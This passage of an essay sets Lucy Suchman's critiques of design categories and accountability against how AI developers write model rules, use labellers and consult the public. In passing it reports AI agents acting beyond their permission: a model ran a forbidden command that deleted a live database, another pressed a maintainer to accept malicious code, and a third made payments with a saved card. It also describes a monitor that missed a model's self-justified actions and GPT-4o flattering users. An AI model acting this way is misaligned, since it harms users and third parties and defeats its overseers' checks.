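The 39% rejection rate suggests that people pay attention when asked to approve plans, but all three agents went wrong over something that was probably not in any plan, as Suchman's account would predict. Stops do best in the table, but somebody still has to specify which actions should trigger them, much as Horvitz's designers had to list the user's possible goals. A rule covering irreversible, destructive or outward-facing actions would catch the database command and the fake accounts, but might let through an ordinary payment with a card the user had saved on the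 site.

Stops also have to be rare enough that people take them seriously. This may be feasible, since Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions by agents using its models through other companies' software were irreversible. But the company could not see everything those agents did, and it again relied on Claude to classify the actions.

A person or program that checks an agent's logged reasoning for trouble may find only a justification for what the agent did. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a similar incident at Anthropic, one of the company's monitors would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model had reasoned that its actions were acceptable.

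Some of these devices produce an exchange, and others only limit what the agent can do. Lee's answer about the video talk settled a question he had not considered, and the agent could use that answer the next time. Keeping the live database out of an agent's reach requires no understanding on either side, and it works just as well on an agent that would delete the data if it could. A spending limit on the traveller's card, likewise, might have stopped the payment, but the agent would still have treated the choice of card as its own to make.

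## The Coordinator, the highway engineers and who answers for a design

A spending limit or a locked database determines in advance what an agent may do, and someone other than the user often sets it. In the 1980s, some office workers used the Coordinator, a program that put a similar structure on their messages. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores designed it so that people would label each message as a request, a promise or some other kind of act. Suchman argued with Winograd about who should decide how other people's work is described. The same question now applies to the companies that write rules for AI models.

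Winograd had written a well-known early program that followed typed instructions about toy blocks, and Flores had been a government minister in Chile. By 1986, when they published *Understanding Computers and Cognition*, they shared many of Suchman's doubts about whether computers could understand people. The Coordinator therefore relied on the sender to specify what a message was for, instead of trying to infer it.

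### From request to completion

Winograd and Flores took their categories from speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin began and John Searle made more systematic. The theory starts from the idea that people do things by speaking. Somebody who says "I'll send it on Friday" makes a promise by saying it. The theory separates the content of a sentence (sending something on Friday) from its force, which is what the speaker does by saying it, such as promising or requesting.

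A Coordinator user chose the force of a message from a small set, typed the content in ordinary words and entered how the message related in time to earlier and later ones. Winograd and Flores called an exchange of this kind a "conversation for action". They drew it as circles joined by lines, in which each circle was a state of the conversation and each line a speech act that moved it to another state. These were the main moves:

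| State of the conversation | Moves open to the person who asked | Moves open to the person asked |
|---|---|---|
| Request made | Withdraw it | Promise, decline or make a counter-offer |
| Counter-offer made | Accept it, decline it or propose something else | |
| Promise made | Withdraw the request | Report that the work is done, or go back on the promise |
| Work reported done | Declare it satisfactory, or send it back | |

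Suppose a manager asks an engineer for a cost estimate by Friday. The engineer offers Monday, the manager accepts, and the conversation moves to "promise made". On Monday the engineer reports that the estimate is done, but the manager finds that it leaves out the price of steel and sends it back, which returns the conversation to "promise made". The conversation ends only when the manager declares the estimate satisfactory. The program could track who owed what to whom, and warn people when a promise was at risk of being broken, without understanding the estimate.

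### Labels as discipline

In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (a 1993 conference paper, revised for a journal in 1994), Suchman first objected to the view of conversation on which the labels were based. Conversation analysts had shown that speakers adjust what they are saying as their listeners respond. For example, an engineer might write "I could probably get to it by Friday" partly to find out whether Friday matters, and learn that there is no hurry. To use the labels as intended, the engineer would have to choose between "promise" and "counter-offer" before sending the message, and the record would show that choice. Winograd and Flores saw the extra clarity as a benefit. They thought people were mostly unaware of the commitments they made at work, and that the program would teach them to notice.

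Her second objection was that somebody else had chosen the categories. She drew on a 1966 lecture in which the sociologist Harvey Sacks asked why teenagers classified cars and their drivers so elaborately. Adults had already classified these young people as "teenagers". By calling themselves "hotrodders", they gained a category whose standards they set and enforced, including how a driver should dress. Sacks called this a revolutionary category. Suchman concluded that people can use categories to control others, and that people can resist by refusing or replacing a category.

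Suchman compared the Coordinator with what the philosopher Michel Foucault called discipline. His example was the eighteenth-century soldier, whom the army drilled in every movement. In her view, the program disciplined people's stated intentions in a similar way and left a record that colleagues could later use to hold each other to account.

Suchman also saw something of a contradiction in how Flores, Winograd and their colleagues promoted the program. They offered it as a cure for a "panicked, confused atmosphere", but wrote that it worked best where people were confident about their position and power. The two statements are compatible, because a firm can have clear lines of authority and still lose track of its promises. But the second statement supports her view that the program reproduced an existing order. A manager and a junior employee can both decline a request with one choice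 from the list, but the junior employee may not feel free to do so.

Evidence about how people used the Coordinator was mixed. Winograd and Flores reported that participants in large software projects had found themselves far more productive. Other field reports, which Suchman cites, found that users took up some features and ignored others. She notes that a designer could blame this on the design or on the users' lack of discipline, but it could also show that people do well with systems they can adapt. This selective use also weakens her comparison with drill, since a soldier cannot ignore the parts he finds unhelpful. Suchman relied on what the designers had written and had no recordings of people at work like those she had made at the copier, so she could not show how strictly anyone enforced the labels.

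### The grandfather's pocket

Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied that Suchman had mistaken a practical structure for a complete theory of human behaviour. He agreed that no set of categories could capture everything that goes on between people, but argued that people can use one and still see what it leaves out, as they can with dance notation. Suchman had also asked why computer scientists keep making up typologies, and he answered that the programs they know how to build cannot work without them.

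Winograd's main argument was that promises, like money, need to be handled more systematically as an organisation grows. Early in the century, his grandfather had run a small business out of his pocket, putting in money from sales and taking out money for purchases. This worked well enough with an employee or two, but as the business grew he had to keep systematic records, partly because the tax authorities wanted more than his memory of the year. Winograd thought that people who meet every day can likewise clear up a vague promise in person, but an organisation with 10,000 employees around the world needs a form for promises that everybody understands, just as two firms settling an account need shared bookkeeping rules.

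He admitted that the approach did not suit every workplace. It had been much more successful in managing engineering changes at a large manufacturing division than among researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. As a rule of thumb, he said, people welcome explicit structure where they had been struggling with paper forms, and tend to resent it where they had been using ordinary email. He also conceded that no one could represent work successfully without the participation of the people doing it. A company selling later versions had added a graphical tool meant to help staff describe their own procedures.

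The bookkeeping comparison supports him on the need for shared records, but payments differ from promises. A payment of £50 is the same amount whether or not anybody records it. The engineer's remark about Friday may not be a definite promise until the engineer has to choose a label, so recording the promise partly creates it. Bookkeeping rules also bind the owner of a business, who may have to show the books to the tax office. Whether the Coordinator bound managers as firmly as their staff would depend on who could safely remind whom of an overdue promise.

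The journal also printed twelve commentaries, and Suchman replied to them and to Winograd in *Speech Acts and Voices* (1995). She explained that she was asking who had produced the categories, for whom, and who had to use them, and was not objecting to general categories themselves. Winograd had described the program's goal as effective coordination "within an organization". Suchman answered that an organisation has no single measure of effectiveness, because its members want different things and some have more say than others. She thought Winograd was speaking for managers, which was legitimate in itself, but was presenting their concerns as everybody's.

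One commentator, Curtis, proposed judging such systems by their performance instead of their politics. Suchman answered that somebody has to define good performance first, and that this is already a political decision. Even if a program regulated work effectively, it would still be an open question whose interests the resulting order served. But she said she was "deeply undecided" about how far a design determines what people do with it.

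### Design from nowhere

In a later essay, *Located accountabilities in technology production* (2002), Suchman turned these questions on her own profession. She described "design from nowhere", in which anonymous designers work as though they had no particular position and deliver solutions to users who could be anyone, anywhere. This approach suits a company that wants to sell one product in many places, since the product has to make sense apart from the people who make and use it.

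The division between designers and users sustains this. Companies assume that a new product needs only technical expertise, and they keep the experts away from the places where people will use it. A usability laboratory stands in for those places. After the sale, people at work customise and maintain the product and fit it in with their other equipment. Suchman regards this as design too, but the official designers do not see it, so the line between the two groups looks natural.

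Designers are also closely tied to their own employers and colleagues. Suchman borrows from Ina Wagner the idea of communities that build an absorbing world in which everybody finds the same decisions obvious and few outsiders can challenge them. She calls the result "detached intimacy". Inside a large company, so many departments stand between each person and the finished product that people can easily feel nobody is responsible for it. Suchman had felt this at Xerox, and notes that people often use it as an excuse.

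Suchman wants to replace design from nowhere with located accountability, an idea she bases on the work of Donna Haraway, a historian of science. Haraway argued that everyone sees the world from some position and therefore sees only part of it. Both conclude that this makes people answerable for how they see, rather than excusing them for what they miss, and Suchman adds that people are also answerable for what they build. In practice, she wants designers to acknowledge whose side of the work they know, learn from people on the other side, and take responsibility for their part in what happens when the system is in use. She also wants them to give up the belief that they control the outcome, which she thinks was always an illusion.

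The proposal describes the attitude designers should take more clearly than the procedure they should follow. It does not specify which users a designer must answer to when users disagree, or what should happen to a designer who does harm. Suchman's own account of a project at a large law firm shows how hard it can be to decide which users to answer to.

Lawyers at the firm told her group about workers on a lower floor who labelled thousands of documents so that the lawyers could search them. The lawyers called this mindless work and thought it suitable for automation or outsourcing. When the researchers went downstairs, they found temporary workers making careful judgements about what each document was, under a supervisor who insisted on a database the lawyers could rely on. The researchers began designing software with the supervisor and her staff that would remove some of the tedium and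 leave the judgements to them.

Then the firm's director of technology telephoned the researchers to say that senior managers were seriously considering closing the operation and sending the documents to the Philippines. He asked them not to tell the supervisor. They kept the secret but arranged to report to him on the project. They went over the report with the supervisor beforehand and used it to explain what the firm would lose if it sent the work away. Meanwhile, the supervisor's staff cut their costs by entering labels straight into the database instead of writing them on paper first, and they successfully challenged outside companies' claims that they could do equally accurate work for much less. When the project ended, the staff's jobs seemed safe for the time being.

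Suchman claims only to have contributed to their efforts. The case supports her view that designers who observe the work will find skills that managers have missed. But it also shows that the researchers, though careful, withheld from the supervisor the fact that mattered most to her. Being aware of their own position did not release them from their obligations to the people who had given them access.

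### The highway engineers' files

The group's other main project was with civil engineers at Caltrans, California's transport department, who were designing a bridge due for completion by 2004. *Organising alignment* (Suchman, 2000) describes their work as storytelling as much as analysis and calculation, because they had to persuade others as they brought people and materials together. Suchman calls this work of making different interests and things fit together "alignment", years before most people had heard the word in connection with AI.

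The engineers kept shared "project files" on paper, a mixture of documents that they consulted throughout a project and that later became its archive. Caltrans had standard categories for these files, and its manual states that no master index is needed because the categories are enough for finding things in time. But Trigg, Blomberg and Suchman (1999), in *Moving document collections online*, report routine troubles with filing. These might arise when, for example, a town council sends a letter about both drainage and noise. The letter could go under either heading, and an engineer who looks under the wrong one may decide that it never arrived.

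Both sides of the argument about the Coordinator applied here. As Winograd would have pointed out, a department with hundreds of projects has good reason to use the same headings for all of them. But the people who wrote the headings could not decide where each letter belonged, so someone in the engineers' office had to do it.

The researchers built a prototype for moving the files online. It combined hardware and software with working practices for scanning, coding and searching the engineers' documents. The main difference from delivering a finished product was that the design included these practices, because someone had to scan a letter and decide how to code it before anyone could find it. Searching also gave engineers another way to reach a document filed under an unexpected heading.

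In *Working artefacts*, Suchman's group describes a prototype as a way to bring researchers, developers and the people at a workplace into agreement about what they are making, as well as a test of whether software works. It succeeds if it looks familiar to all of them but is still recognisably new. Making such a prototype takes people who can build as well as people who can observe. In an interview that Malone quotes, Suchman said that having computer scientists on the team had made a tremendous difference.

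The move created a new problem, because engineers now had paper and digital versions of a collection that was still growing, and Trigg and colleagues found it difficult to keep the two consistent. The project therefore produced a prototype in one work group and a good account of what such a move involves, which is weaker evidence than a system still in use ten years later would have been. In an interview at PARC in August 1999, Suchman said she had, "more than ever, a sense of the immovability of these institutions" (transcript in Suchman (2000), *I have, more than ever, a sense of the immovability*).

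### Who writes the rules and who labels the answers

A company that trains a language model also decides how the model will interpret and answer other people's requests. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic write the documents that set out how their models should behave. Companies that build products on the models add instructions, and the public usually uses these products without seeing those instructions or having a say in them.

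The labellers are in much the same position as the workers on the law firm's lower floor. In their paper on InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States and South-East Asia. OpenAI's researchers wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, so the model learned the researchers' preferences as well as the labellers'. The paper acknowledges that neither group represents everyone the model would affect.

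The chat room gave those labellers somewhere to raise doubts. Workers further down a chain of contractors may have less opportunity to do so. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that a contractor's employees in Kenya had been labelling descriptions of violence and abuse for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour. The Data Workers' Inquiry, which the sociologist Milagros Miceli and colleagues launched in 2024, has data workers investigate and describe their own workplaces. This resembles what Suchman's group did at the law firm, except that the workers speak publicly for themselves. The companies that buy their labels, however, don't have to change anything in response.

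Developers have also asked the public about the rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The resulting constitution had about a 50% overlap with Anthropic's own, and put more weight on impartiality and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. A research model that Anthropic trained on it showed less social bias than a model trained on the company's version and was about equally capable. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle about disability rights from this exercise to Claude's constitution.

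OpenAI tried something similar with its Model Spec in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to judge possible answers to questions on which people's values differ, then compared their judgements with what the Spec would recommend. The judgements mostly matched the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI changed some passages and decided against other changes.

Both exercises changed a text, but each company chose the method and decided which results to adopt, and no participant could oblige it to explain a refusal. A survey also asks people about principles or sample answers, before or apart from their own work. The engineers could hardly have said in a survey where their letters would go missing. These weaknesses matter more than the small numbers, because a thousand well-chosen people are enough to measure opinion quite accurately.

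### What "AI" leaves out

In a 2023 article, *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI*, Suchman applied the question of categories to the term "AI" itself. She observes that people argue about whether AI will help or harm them while taking for granted that it is a single thing. She thinks the arguments strengthen this assumption, because something so controversial must presumably exist. Companies benefit, since money and attention flow to the supposed thing, and critics who warn of its power may help them without meaning to. She accepts that the techniques are real, but wants people to ask which ones are used, where, by whom and with what effects.

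The deletion of Jason Lemkin's database shows why this advice is useful. Saying "An AI destroyed a company's data" leads people to discuss whether machines can be trusted. A more specific description would include a model that ran a forbidden command and a product that let it reach live data during a freeze. Replit could change the product without waiting for a better model.

Her advice can also hide faults that many products share. One model may underlie thousands of products, so a tendency it acquired in training can appear in all of them. Somebody who studies each workplace separately might mistake a shared fault for a series of local accidents, and general terms help people notice the pattern. Suchman tested the Coordinator's categories by asking who used them and what they did for those users, and that seems the right test for these terms too.

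### One standard for hundreds of millions

Developers have a strong reply to the demand for located design. Suchman's group spent long periods with one law firm and one group of engineers. A general assistant serves hundreds of millions of people, who use it for help with homework, tax forms and grief, and developers can't build a prototype alongside each of them. Requiring located design would therefore rule out general assistants, which many of those people would regard as a loss.

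They can add that a published standard is a form of accountability, and in some ways a better one than a good relationship with a few users. Anyone can read it, quote it and compare it with what the model does. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec that models should not be sycophantic, so critics did not have to persuade the company that flattery was a fault. After many users complained, OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

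The same episode shows that a published standard is not enough on its own. OpenAI later explained that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because its measurements looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. OpenAI had a written rule but no way to measure violations of it, and it gave the numbers more weight than the testers. Suchman had told Curtis thirty years before that a test of performance depends on what somebody has decided to count.

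The choice between one standard and many local designs is also less stark than the reply implies, because a general model usually reaches people through somebody's product. A hospital that uses one to advise on drugs could work with its doctors and nurses as Suchman's group worked with the engineers, without having to study hundreds of millions of users. If they find that the model recommends a dose before asking about allergies, the hospital can change the surrounding software and check the effect on its own wards.

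But the hospital cannot change the model's training. If the nurses trace a fault to what labellers were told to prefer, they can report it to the developer, who may never have been on a ward and has many other customers. People outside the contract have even less recourse. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressed to accept malicious code had not chosen the model, agreed to the test or helped write its rules, and could do little at the time except refuse the code.
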